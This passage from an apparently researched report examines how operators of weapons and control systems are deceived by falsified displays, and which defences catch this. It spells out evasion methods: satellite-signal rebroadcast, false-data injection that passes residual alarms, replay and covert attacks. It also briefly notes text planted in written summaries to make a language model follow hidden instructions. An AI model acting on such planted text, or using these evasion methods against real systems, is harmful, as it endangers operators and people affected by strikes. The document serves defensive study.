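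A missing alert impaired the officers' responses far more than a false one. When the sentinel gave no alert during an attack, the officers grew suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond. The researchers classed 21.9 per cent of these responses as over-reliance on the system and another 17.2 per cent as less desirable for other reasons. The remaining 61 per cent or so were highly desirable, compared with 95.3 per cent after a false alert. An alert made the officers more suspicious only when there was a real attack. When the alert was false, they apparently checked and saw that nothing was wrong.

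The study also found that officers who were more suspicious made worse decisions and took longer to make them. This doesn't show that suspicion caused the poorer performance, since a confusing mission could both make people suspicious and slow them down.

Barry Horowitz of the University of Virginia, one of the researchers, described related exercises with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in which the monitor detected the attack and suggested a remedy. One pilot would still have ended the mission for fear that more of the attack was to come, according to *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, an American military-communications association. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on call, and a third worried that the monitor itself might be under attack.

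The third pilot had a point, because warnings are also shown to the operator, and an attacker who can forge one could use it to stop a legitimate mission.

### Automation bias

Keating blames failures of human review on automation bias, which is excessive trust in machines. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as some of the officers did when the sentinel gave no warning, or they follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

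In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator that displayed an engine fire message while the engine's other readings were normal. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A weapon reviewer might similarly tell investigators, sincerely, about confirming evidence that was never on the screen.

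The largest experiment on the subject in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the system or analyst as more or less competent.

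People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected how much they deferred to it. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make wary reviewers more trusting. This is a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different members of the public and did not train anyone.

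Automation bias makes a falsified display more effective, but such a display can deceive people without it. The altered scans fooled the radiologists even though no machine was advising them. Training against automation bias can help only when people still have some accurate information to notice.

### What helps people notice

| People | What was false | What stayed true | Warning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
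| 3 radiologists | Tumours in a scan | Nothing that showed the change | None, then a full explanation | Attack success fell from 99.2% to 70% for added tumours, and from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones |
| 30 airline pilots | Glideslope | Runway lights | Knew the study's subject only | All noticed, most of them about a minute before touchdown |
| 30 student pilots | Heading, distance, time, speed | Map, some instruments, outside view in two flights | Apparently none | Average response after 46.7 seconds; no detection rate |
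| 36 drone operators | Drone's reported position | Camera video | Knew of possible attacks; prompted to check | About 83% of 641 checks correct |

A second view seems to help people most in noticing a false display. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, since reading a scan is not much like landing an aircraft. But a second view gives people something to check the display against, and the pilots themselves said the runway lights gave the attack away. It helps only if people look at it. The student pilots had an accurate map and the radiologists had no second view, but a student who never looked at the map was no better off than the radiologists.

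The evidence on whether warnings help is weaker than it first appears. Only *CT-GAN* tested the same people before and after an explanation, and it also changed their task. The radiologists first looked for cancer and later for fakes, so some of their improvement may have come from the change of task. Even after the explanation, they correctly judged whether a tumour was real only 61 per cent of the time.

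Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to gather new evidence. Ten minutes with an altered scan did not help the radiologists, because they had only the same altered picture to look at. Waiting helped the airline pilots because the runway lights came into view. A weapon reviewer may run out of time before new evidence arrives. Someone with one minute to veto a strike who took as long to respond as the average student pilot would have 13 seconds left, and might use that time to look for a broken instrument.

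Many people support practice with simulated attacks, but hardly anyone has measured its effect. All 30 airline pilots found the simulated attacks useful, and 28 said such training would be valuable, though they were answering the person who had just run the experiment. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), from a University of Virginia project on drone pilots, also lists a healthy level of suspicion, even when no alert has sounded, as a benefit of simulator training. None of these studies trained people and then measured whether they caught more attacks. The ten-second difference between the most and least experienced students suggests that general flying experience, at least, is no substitute for knowing about the attack.

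### The cost of distrust

People who learn that a display can be false also begin to doubt true ones. Once the radiologists knew about the tampering, they labelled many genuine findings as fake and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues think a doctor who expects to be wrong so often may decide not to report a suspicious scan.

The airline pilots reacted more drastically to false terrain and collision alarms. Afterwards, 29 of the 30 felt at least some distrust of each system. Twelve switched off the terrain alarm and 11 switched off collision avoidance, or 38 per cent of cases across the two attacks. One pilot compared the alarms to "crying wolf". An attacker might therefore gain more from a series of obvious false alarms than from one convincing false display, because the crew may eventually disable the warning system themselves. Operators in GAO's tests had similarly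 stopped looking at a warning light that was always red.

When false displays are rare, reviewers can reject far more true displays than false ones. Suppose, in another invented example, that an attacker falsifies one display in every 1,000, and that reviewers judge 83 per cent of displays correctly, whether the displays are true or false. In 10,000 displays, the reviewers catch about 8 of the 10 false ones. They also reject about 1,700 of the 9,990 true ones, or roughly 200 for every false one they catch. In air defence, some of the true displays they reject could show real missiles.

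The Air Force officers' results are less discouraging, because they handled almost all the false alerts well. They may have done better because they could investigate further and settle whether an alert was real. A false alarm does little harm if a reviewer can resolve the doubt in a few seconds, but if that takes an hour, reviewers will either miss the engagement or learn to suppress their doubts.

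### How close these experiments come to weapon review

No public experiment, including GAO's weapon tests, appears to have measured how often people who approve or veto strikes notice a falsified display. Militaries may have run such tests in secret. Gay and colleagues tested military officers, but the officers were supervising a vehicle, not approving or vetoing strikes. Comparable figures for power-plant operators and air-traffic controllers are also scarce, even though Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, took place in a control room.

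The University of Michigan's *Vehicle Controls & Behaviors* programme lists a project with the US Army, begun in 2025, that may provide more evidence. It studies how to present threats to the operators of autonomous ground vehicles when an enemy attacks the vehicles' perception, so that operators can respond quickly and accurately without being overloaded.

Real reviewers would have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They expect an enemy to deceive them, they often work in teams, and they may be able to call another unit. Several airline pilots said that the lack of a second crew member had limited them. In other respects reviewers would be worse off. A reviewer on another continent cannot check the display against the scene itself, as a pilot can by looking at the runway. Reviewers also get no hint from an experimenter that something unusual might happen, and they may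 go for years without meeting an attack, whereas the volunteers met several in an afternoon.

The experiments still give rough values for *d*, the share of errors that a reviewer misses when the view is false. The radiologists, who had no warning and no second view, missed about 96 to 99 per cent of the alterations, so the 95 per cent in the invented example was not too pessimistic. The drone operators, who had a true video and a prompt to look at it, were wrong about 17 per cent of the time. If *d* were 17 per cent and everything else in the example stayed the same, the share of engagements that end in a wrong strike would fall from 2.6 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

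## Signatures, attestation and trusted display hardware

The radiologists who missed nearly every altered scan could only look at the images. A computer can also check the data behind an image before anyone sees it. Engineers have built such checks for every stage between sensor and screen. These checks test whether data are unaltered, current and from the stated source, but can't establish that the data are true.

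### Signing at the sensor

To sign a video, a camera first calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that can be computed from data of any length. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another video with the same hash. The camera then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key made the signature, but can't use the public key to make new signatures.

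If a device's signature on the data is valid and its key is still secret, the data hasn't changed since the device signed it. The signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. A camera will sign a picture of a decoy, and malware inside the camera can alter the picture before the camera signs it.

Designers therefore try to sign as early as possible. Sandia's *Systems and methods for verification and authentication of remote sensing imagery*, a patent application from 2021, describes signing hardware connected directly to the imaging sensor. The drone maker Parrot sells a model that uses a protected chip to sign photographs along with the drone's serial number, the time and the GPS location. Parrot's *Photo Signature* goes too far in saying that this can prove to a court where and when the drone took a picture, since a drone that has received a false GPS signal will sign the wrong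 location.

Live video needs many signatures, since the viewer can't wait for the end of the recording. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), from an industry body for security cameras, has the camera sign one short group of frames at a time. Each group opens with a complete image, and the later frames mostly record changes to it. If *H* is the hash function, *I* the opening image and *F* a later frame, the camera records for each later frame

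*H*(*H*(*I*), *H*(*F*)).

Replacing a group's opening image changes every hash in that group. The camera signs the list of hashes together with the time, a running counter and the hash of the previous group's opening image. This last hash links each group to the one before, so deleting, inserting or reordering groups breaks the chain.

The committee behind the most widely used video formats has developed a similar mechanism, described in *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025). It works while the camera is encoding live video. A reviewer who switches to a drone's camera mid-flight has to wait briefly, because the software can't verify the first segment it receives until the next one arrives.

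ONVIF concedes that its signing method does not cover some data that can affect how the video looks. It also notes that anyone can remove the signatures, after which a player reports "not signed" instead of "not authentic". Software on a weapon's display would have to treat both results as failures, or an attacker could bypass the check by removing the signatures.

### Images that software has edited

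A signature covers exact bits, so even harmless changes break it. If software crops a picture, compresses it again or draws a box around a target, the camera's signature no longer matches. The Content Credentials standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, addresses this by attaching a signed history to which the camera and each later program can add a record of what they did. A reviewer's software can then trace the picture back to its source.

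In January 2025 the National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts encouraged organisations to prepare for the standard. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) suggests that providers of satellite imagery consider using it, possibly through software updates to systems already in service. It also explains that a network without an internet connection can check signatures against certificates copied onto it in advance. A military headquarters would probably need to check signatures this way.

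C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) explains that the credentials contain claims about a picture, that the signer of those claims can be verified, and that the claims may still be wrong. An early version of the standard even accepted certificates that people had issued to themselves. The coalition has since introduced a list of known certificates, and the guidance also covers a conformance programme.

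The NSA advises that missing credentials should not automatically make a picture less trustworthy. This makes sense for the public internet, where most genuine pictures have none. It would be a bad rule for a strike display, because a military chooses its own cameras and can require signatures.

### Is there a standard for military drone video?

There doesn't seem to be a public military standard for signing drone video, though a restricted one may exist. *Standards baseline*, from the open-source project stanag4609, lists the NATO and American documents that govern drone video, including an overall American profile from June 2025. The documents cover picture formats, location data, timing and much else, but none of their titles or stated roles mentions signatures.

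The existing rules require a timestamp and a checksum in every packet of a drone's metadata, according to ImpleoTV's *UAS LDS Packet example*. The checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can edit the packet and calculate a new checksum because the calculation uses no secret key.

Encryption gives more protection, since an outsider without the key can't read the video or convincingly replace it. But Weir (2026), in *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, points out that anyone who has the key to encrypted video files can do whatever they like with them. Malware in a ground station that decrypts the video could do the same.

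Weir, who works for the recorder maker Ampex, proposes putting signed hashes in military video's existing metadata channel, so that ordinary players can still show the picture. The traditional way to authenticate such a recording is to ask a witness, such as the crew of a patrol aircraft or the operator who watched a drone's feed, but a long-range autonomous drone may not have one.

### Is the picture current?

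A recording keeps its valid signatures when an attacker replays it. ONVIF's suggested validation steps check the signatures, the hashes and the order of the frames, but not whether the signed times are current. These steps are mainly useful to investigators and courts, who usually look at old video. A control room following them would mark a replay of yesterday's empty courtyard as authentic.

The simplest remedy is for the operator's software to compare the signed time with its own clock and reject anything more than, say, two seconds old. This works only if both clocks are right. Many drones set theirs by satellite navigation, so an attacker who fakes the satellite signal might move a drone's clock forward a day, record the video it signs, and play that video to the operator the next day.

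A one-time challenge avoids the need for synchronized clocks. The operator station sends a random number that it has never used before, and the camera includes the number in its next signature, so an old recording can't contain it. If the answer comes back after 0.3 seconds, the signature is at most 0.3 seconds old. The method requires a two-way link, which an enemy can jam and which a drone keeping radio silence can't use.

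A challenge only shows that the signature is new. A device with old readings in its memory will sign them together with the challenge, and the check will pass.

### Rebroadcasting a genuine signal

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, authenticates the messages in its civilian signal, so a receiver can confirm that they came from the satellites. An attacker who can't forge these messages can still receive the genuine signal in one place and rebroadcast it to a victim in another, an attack called meaconing.

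It works because a receiver calculates its position from the time each signal takes to arrive, and the authentication covers only the messages. Suppose the attacker's antenna is at *a* and satellite *i* is at *s*ᵢ. The signal travels from the satellite to the attacker and then an extra distance *d* to the victim, whose receiver measures

*r*ᵢ = |*s*ᵢ − *a*| + *d* + *c* × *b*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver doesn't know *b*, so it solves for it along with its own position. Since *d* is the same for every satellite, the receiver mistakes it for clock error and concludes that it is at *a*, where the attacker's antenna is. Every message passes authentication.

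A relay from 300 metres away adds only a microsecond of delay. A receiver with a very accurate clock could detect this, but an ordinary limit on message age would not catch it.

Pant, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MIXED-SENSE*, tested the effect on a real drone in an indoor flight hall at Purdue University. They fed it the positions it would have calculated if a second drone flying nearby had been rebroadcasting satellite signals. The drone left its route and crashed, and the autopilot's fault monitor raised no alarm. They didn't transmit real satellite signals or test Galileo's authentication, but they cite two studies in which such attacks succeeded against Galileo.

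An operator's map would have shown that drone at the position it had calculated, which was wrong. Signing the position reports and answering every challenge would not have corrected the error.

### Attesting the software

Software between the sensor and the screen labels targets, calculates blast areas and writes summaries, and a signature made at the sensor can't cover any of that work. Attestation checks the software itself. Before each program starts, the computer sends the program's hash to a security chip, which combines it with a running value *R*:

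*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), *H*(program)).

A program that starts later can't erase an earlier entry, because the chip only adds to the value, *R*. Another computer then sends a challenge, and the chip signs it together with *R*. If *R* matches the value for the approved software, the device started with only that software.

Approved software may still have flaws that an attacker can exploit once it is running, so a single report at start-up isn't enough. What the chip measures also matters. Checking the engineering programs on the disk would have missed fast16, which altered them only in memory, but attestation of everything the computer loaded would have included fast16 itself.

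Attestation does little against text planted to mislead a language model. The chip can confirm that the approved model wrote a summary, but that model can still follow instructions hidden in the text.

### From the program to the screen

American security criteria from the 1980s required a trusted path, which lets a person "communicate directly with the Trusted Computing Base", as *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* quotes them. This base is the part of a computer that the security of everything else depends on.

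An ordinary program has no such path. It asks the operating system to draw something, and a long series of libraries and drivers turns the request into pixels. Malware that controls the operating system can change the result at any stage. Moving all this drawing software into the trusted part is unattractive because it is among the largest and most complicated components of an operating system (Amiri Sani, 2017), and a larger trusted part has more places for flaws.

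*Trusted Display on Untrusted Commodity Platforms* (Yu, Gligor and Zhou, 2015) describes a system that leaves the ordinary graphics software in place and adds a small program to separate a protected application's graphics memory from that of other programs. The added code was about a hundredth the size of comparable services, and the slowdown was fairly modest.

*Fidelius* (2018) was a prototype for web browsing on a computer whose operating system the attacker controls. A protected area of the processor handled the sensitive data, and small devices on the keyboard and monitor cables carried it to and from the user.

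By 2021 the technique was fast enough for moving pictures. *Rushmore* (2021) displayed protected and ordinary pixels on a phone's screen at the same time. It decrypted and displayed large animated images at around 30 frames a second, and slowed ordinary applications by less than 5 per cent. A drone's camera view could plausibly run in a protected window at that speed, though a weapon's control station is very different from a phone.

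A trusted path delivers a program's pixels intact, even if the data behind them is false. Its protection also stops where the path ends, so if it ends at the monitor cable, altered software inside the monitor can still change the picture.

Some designers use a separate small screen instead. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes an earlier device that showed bank customers the main details of a payment to confirm. A weapon's control station could have a similar screen showing only the firing mode, the target's coordinates and whether an abort has taken effect. The operator would have to compare it with the main display, but many probably wouldn't, judging by the student pilots who overlooked an accurate map.

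### Comparing the pixels

IntegriScreen was meant to avoid relying on the user's attention. A camera continuously films the screen of a computer that may be completely compromised, and the system checks that the request the computer sends matches what the user did on the screen. In a weapon system, the same check could expose an operator station that displays "abort" but transmits "continue".

The same idea can be used in reverse to check the display. A separate, trusted computer works out what the screen should show and compares that with the camera's picture of the screen. Unlike a screenshot, the camera's picture includes anything that a compromised monitor has added.

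This would work best for items that stay in one place, such as a mode indicator. To check a map that the operator scrolls and zooms, the trusted computer would have to draw the same map itself. It would also have to tolerate glare and small differences in colour or position. An attacker could hide changes within that tolerance, because moving a target by one street may shift its symbol by only a few pixels.

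### Which checks would have caught Stuxnet?

At Natanz, the infected controllers sent recorded readings to the display software, which drew them accurately. A camera facing the operators' screens would therefore have shown nothing wrong, and a trusted path would have delivered the same false picture. Signed messages would not have helped either, because the infected controllers would have signed the recorded readings, stamped them with the current time and answered any challenge correctly.

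If the sensors had signed their signals together with a time or a counter, and the operator station had verified the signatures, the valve attack could have been exposed. The recorded signals would have had old times or repeated counter values. Without a time or counter, the recording would have passed verification every time it was replayed.

Where a reading is signed also matters. If Langner is right that the attackers also overwrote the pressure sensors' corrections, a signature made after the correction would have certified a false pressure, so the sensor would have had to sign its raw signal.

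Stuxnet's later speed attack left a stale number on the screen. If the frequency converters had signed and timestamped their speed reports, the operator station would have detected that no new ones were arriving. Attestation could have caught the replay that Symantec describes on the Windows computer, because that replay depended on a substituted library file.

Attestation of the controllers would have been the most useful check, because both attacks added code to them. The attestation would have had to come from protected hardware in the controller, since an infected laptop showed engineers a clean copy of the program.

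Someone also has to decide which program counts as approved. If an engineer had approved the program from an infected project file, the verifier would have used the malicious version as its reference and passed it.

### Stolen keys, suppliers and old equipment

A thief with a device's private key can sign anything in its name. The Realtek certificate that Stuxnet's developers stole stayed valid for nearly six months after they first used it. On a network without an internet connection, preloaded certificates keep working after they are revoked until someone brings in news of the revocation. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone also gets the chip that holds its key, so the chip has to protect the key even when it is taken apart.

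Compromised suppliers are harder to defend against because their access is legitimate. Langner thinks Stuxnet reached Natanz on the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's. A supplier could likewise deliver a radar with malicious code already installed, along with a genuine key and an attestation value that matches the software the buyer approved.

Most equipment in service, like the pressure sensors at Natanz, can't sign anything. An owner can attach a signing device to an old sensor, but the wire between them remains unprotected.

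Langner estimates that industrial plants take around ten years to adopt new control technology, because owners wait until it is proven. Manufacturers can also be slow. Siemens took two years to fix one of the flaws in its engineering software that Stuxnet exploited. When Langner wrote in 2013, there was still no fix for the method of overwriting a controller's sensor readings.

Camera signing is still new. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, the version manufacturers will certify products against, is a release candidate that ONVIF expects to finish at the end of 2026.

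### Delay and computing cost

A camera can't sign a group of frames until the group is complete. If a group lasts two seconds and the chip needs half a second to sign it, the first frame stays unverified for two and a half seconds. A reviewer with a minute to veto a strike can tolerate that delay, and ONVIF recommends splitting long groups to shorten it. ONVIF also lets the camera send frames immediately and add the signature later, because holding the video back would make it uneven.

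Hashes add little data to video. Thirty 256-bit hashes a second add 7,680 bits a second, or about 0.4 per cent of a 2-megabit-per-second stream. Making a signature takes considerably more computation than calculating a hash, which is one reason to sign groups of frames instead of single frames.

*PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification* (2026) argues that signatures may need too much processing and memory, and add too much delay, for small drones. The paper deals with the short radio messages in which drones identify themselves, where a signature can be longer than the message.

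Signatures will also get bigger. Weir reports that the American government wants to retire most of today's public-key methods by 2030 and replace them all by 2033, because future quantum computers could break them. Weir suggests allowing up to about 2,000 bytes for each block of signature data, but the smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of the new American standards, is 2,420 bytes. Sending one such signature every second would add about 1 per cent to the same video stream. Replacing the signing chips in weapons that stay in service for decades may be the harder problem.

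### Which attacks each check catches

In the table, "stopped" means the attacker can't produce the false display, "detected" means the check fails and software can raise a warning, and "missed" means the check passes. The entries assume that all keys are secret, that sensors sign their raw measurements and the operator station verifies the signatures, and that attestation covers every program except the monitor's and repeats during operation. They also assume that the trusted path ends at the monitor cable and that the pixel check uses a camera facing the screen.

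| Attack point | Sensor signature | Signature with freshness | Attestation | Trusted path | Pixel check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor: rebroadcast satellite signal | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Controller: replay, as in Stuxnet | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Computation: altered simulation, as in fast16 | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
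| Data link: altered readings | Detected | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data link: replayed readings | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Radar's own computer: false labels | Missed | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Operator station: altered picture | Missed | Missed | Detected | Stopped | Detected |
| Monitor: altered internal software | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
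| Written summary: planted text | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

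## Testing displayed data against physics

A reading can carry a valid signature and a fresh timestamp and still be physically impossible. If a pump is pushing water into a closed tank, the level has to rise, so a steady level on the screen means something is wrong with the pump, the tank or the screen. Software can run this check continuously if engineers give it a model, a set of equations that predict what each sensor should report. The residual is the difference between a reading and its prediction.

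Because this test examines the content of the data, it can catch a false reading from a device whose keys and software pass every check. However, it can miss false readings, because they sometimes fit the equations as well as true ones do.

### The residual and its alarm

Power companies have used residuals for decades to find faulty meters. A control centre receives more readings than it strictly needs, so its software can check them against one another. In the simplest model, each reading is a weighted sum of the quantities the operator wants to know, plus a small error:

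*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of unknown quantities, *H* the table of weights, and *e* the meters' errors. On a power grid, *H* depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings, and the residual is *z* − *Hx̂*.

Residuals are never exactly zero, because meters aren't perfect. The chi-squared alarm allows for this. It divides each residual by the meter's typical error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the errors follow a bell curve, the sum follows the chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can pick a threshold that the sum exceeds only once in, say, 100 checks when the readings are genuine. Any sum above the threshold sets off the alarm.

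Suppose two meters measure the same voltage, each with a typical error of 1 volt, and they read 100.5 and 99.5. The best estimate is their average, 100. The residuals are 0.5 and −0.5, and their squares add up to 0.5. That is below the one-in-100 threshold, which is 6.6 in this case, so the alarm does not sound.

If an attacker adds 10 volts to the first reading only, the estimate becomes 105 and the residuals become 5.5 and −5.5. The sum of their squares rises to 60.5 and the alarm goes off. But if the attacker adds 10 volts to both readings, the estimate becomes 110 and the residuals are still 0.5 and −0.5. The sum stays at 0.5, so the alarm does not go off, and the operator sees a voltage that is 10 volts too high.

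Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any linear model. The attacker first chooses *c*, the error that the operator's estimate should contain, and then adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

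which is the old one. In the example with two meters, *H* is simply a pair of ones, so *Hc* means the same shift on both. The threshold plays no part in the proof, and a more sensitive alarm would therefore not help.

The attacker doesn't have to control every meter. On a simulated grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, falsifying one chosen quantity by a chosen amount required only 10 meters in most cases. Liu and colleagues concede that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain, and must alter the readings before the software uses them. They also tested the attack only on a simplified, linear version of the grid's equations.

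A defender can exploit the attacker's need to keep false readings consistent. In the example with two meters, protecting either one is enough, because a shift on the other then shows up in the residual.

### Why a replay passes the test

A plant changes over time and responds to commands, so its model has to include both:

*x*(next) = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*,
*y* = *Cx* + *v*.

The first line gives the plant's next state from its present state *x* and the command *u*, and the second gives the sensor reading *y*. The terms *w* and *v* are random disturbances and errors. The software predicts each reading, calculates the residual, and uses it to correct its estimate of the state. The chi-squared alarm adds up the squared residuals over a window of recent readings.

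In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli showed that a recording often passes this test even though the plant is now doing something different. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) restates the proof.

The controller calculates its estimate from the readings and its commands from the estimate. During a replay, both therefore come from the recording, apart from whatever remains of the estimate the controller held when the attack began. Let *d* be the gap between the controller's current estimate and the one it held at the same point while the attacker was recording. Both estimates go through the same arithmetic with the same readings, so the readings cancel out when one subtracts them:

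*d*(next) = *α* × *d*, where *α* = (*A* + *BL*)(1 − *KC*).

*L* sets how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate, and *K* how far each reading corrects that estimate. (This is the version for a single quantity. With several, the letters stand for matrices.)

If *α* lies between −1 and 1, as it does in many stable systems, the gap shrinks with every reading. With *α* = 0.5, a gap of 8 units falls below 0.01 after ten readings. From then on, the residuals are practically the same as those from the recorded period, when the plant was running normally, so the alarm goes off no more often than usual. If *α* is larger than 1, the gap grows and the alarm soon sounds.

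An attacker doesn't need a model of the plant to replay recorded sensor readings. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares the method to intruders recording security video and playing it back during a break-in.

A replay is easiest to catch at the start, because the gap is largest then. Stuxnet waited for steady pressures, which would have kept the gap small. But its recording was only 21 seconds long, and software that looked for exact repeats could probably have noticed the loop, since noisy readings hardly ever produce the same sequence twice. The theory assumes a more careful attacker, whose recording lasts as long as the attack.

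### A secret change to the commands

Mo and Sinopoli also proposed a remedy in which the controller adds a small, secret, random change to each command. Control engineers call this change a watermark. The live plant responds to it, but an attacker's recording doesn't show that response because it was made before the controller chose the change.

Suppose a valve holds a flow at 100 units and the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Before each reading, the software randomly raises or lowers the flow by 2 units by nudging the valve. The effect of each nudge fades before the next one. The attacker made the recording before the watermark was in use. The readings below are invented.

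| Nudge | Live reading | Replayed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | 102.4 | 100.7 |
| −2 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| −2 | 98.9 | 100.4 |
| +2 | 101.6 | 99.8 |

To test the readings, the software subtracts 100 from each one, reverses the sign wherever the nudge was negative, and averages the results. The result is 1.9 for the live readings and about 0.2 for the replayed ones. Over many such tests, live data would average 2 and a replay 0. Averaging four readings halves the random error to 0.5, so these two averages are four standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the software would miss about 2 per cent of replays and raise a false alarm in about 2 per cent of tests on live data.

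With *n* nudges of size *s* and a random error of *σ* in each reading, the separation is *s*√*n*/*σ* standard deviations. Halving the size of the nudges therefore requires four times as many readings for the same separation.

A later recording would contain old nudges, which would add to the spread and make the average a poorer test. Comparing each reading with its own nudge is better. The chance that the old directions match the new ones all four times is only 1 in 16, and wherever they differ, the reading is about 4 units from its prediction. After ten nudges, the chance of a complete match is 1 in 1,024.

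### What the watermark gains and costs

The general formulas that Yaghooti and colleagues give are easier to read for a plant with one command and one directly measured quantity. Without an attack, the alarm's sum over *N* readings averages *N*. During a replay of watermarked data, the average rises by

2*N* × *b*²*q* / [*σ*²(1 − *α*²)].

Here *q* is the watermark's variance (the average square of the nudges), *b* is how far one unit of command moves the quantity, and *σ* is the residual's normal standard deviation. The 2 appears because the mismatch contains two unrelated sets of nudges, the current ones in the prediction and the old ones in the recording.

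In the valve example, *q* is 4, *b* and *σ* are both 1, and *α* is zero. Over four readings, the average sum rises by 32, from 4 to 36. The one-in-100 threshold for four readings is about 13.

The nudges also make the plant run less smoothly. Control engineers measure this with a score that penalises both deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. The watermark raises the score by

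(*U* + *b*²*S*) × *q*,

where *U* is the penalty for effort and *S* is the long-run penalty for pushing the quantity off target. Both formulas are proportional to *q*, so doubling the watermark's variance doubles the rise in the alarm's sum and also doubles the cost.

An operator will usually care more about how soon the alarm goes off than about how far the sum rises. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, use a running total that grows when a reading looks replayed, shrinks when it looks live and never falls below zero. If false alarms are rare, the worst average delay, in readings, is roughly

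ln(*F*) / *D*.

*F* is the average number of readings between false alarms, and *D* measures how different live and replayed readings look. For the valve and the unwatermarked recording, *D* is 2²/2, or 2. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 readings, the delay is about ln(10,000)/2, or 4.6 readings. With nudges of 1 unit, it would be about 18 readings. At one reading every ten seconds, the larger nudges would expose the replay in about 46 seconds. The smaller ones would take about three minutes, which is too long for a reviewer who has one minute to veto a strike.

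These delays are calculations, and the research on watermarks also relies heavily on simulation. Yaghooti and colleagues simulated a small hovering drone and found that detection worked best with one reading every 0.1 seconds. When readings were very frequent, noise hid the watermark's effect. But the control score at 0.1 seconds was 38 per cent worse than with a reading every 0.01 seconds, so making replays easier to detect would have made the drone fly less smoothly.

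Cohen and colleagues did measure detection rates on data from working radars, but their neural network used neither a physical model nor a watermark.

### Making watermarks practical

Attacks are rare, so a permanent watermark disturbs the plant for years to catch something that may never happen. In *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) propose using two thresholds. The controller starts adding the watermark when the estimated probability of an attack passes the lower threshold, and raises the alarm if it then passes the higher one. This avoids most of the disturbance, but it depends on the unwatermarked readings first giving some reason for suspicion, and a good replay attack gives very little.

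A model of the plant can be difficult to obtain. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) describes software that learns the plant's behaviour while the plant runs and adjusts the watermark as it learns. The method assumes that nobody attacks during the learning phase. If malware is already in the controller, the software could learn to treat the attacker's data as normal.

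Vehicles pose a further difficulty because most watermark tests assume a fixed model, and a vehicle's behaviour changes as it moves. For example, a steering command has a different effect at high speed than at low speed. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2019) adapted the test to a model that changes over time and detected replays on a simulated vehicle. Such tests are mathematically guaranteed to catch a persistent attack if they run for an infinite time. In practice, the software uses a limited window of readings and can miss a short attack, which may be all an attacker needs against a weapon.

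### An attacker who knows the model

A watermark exposes an attacker who replaces the readings but does much less against one who edits the true ones. The control engineer Roy Smith described such a covert attack in *A decoupled feedback structure for covertly appropriating networked control systems* (2011).

Suppose the attacker adds a change *a* to the controller's command *u*, and a model *G* gives the plant's response to any command. The attacker calculates *Ga*, the effect of the added change, and subtracts it from the sensor's reading. For a linear plant, the controller then receives

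*G*(*u* + *a*) − *Ga* = *Gu*,

which is the response it expected. If the added command raises the pressure by 50 units, the attacker takes 50 off the reading. The remaining signal still contains the plant's natural noise, its response to the operator's commands and its response to the watermark, because all of these come from the real plant.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of this research, explains that a covert attack's effect never reaches the detector, so in theory an attacker with perfect knowledge can do unlimited damage. Real attackers have imperfect models. If an attack adds 50 units to a reading and the attacker's model is wrong by 10 per cent, the attacker might subtract only 45. An alarm could easily detect the remaining 5 units if the normal error is 1 unit. A patient attacker could make a smaller change and hide the remainder in the noise.

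An attacker may also be able to learn the model from inside the system. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) points out that someone who watches the commands and readings for long enough can work out how the plant responds.

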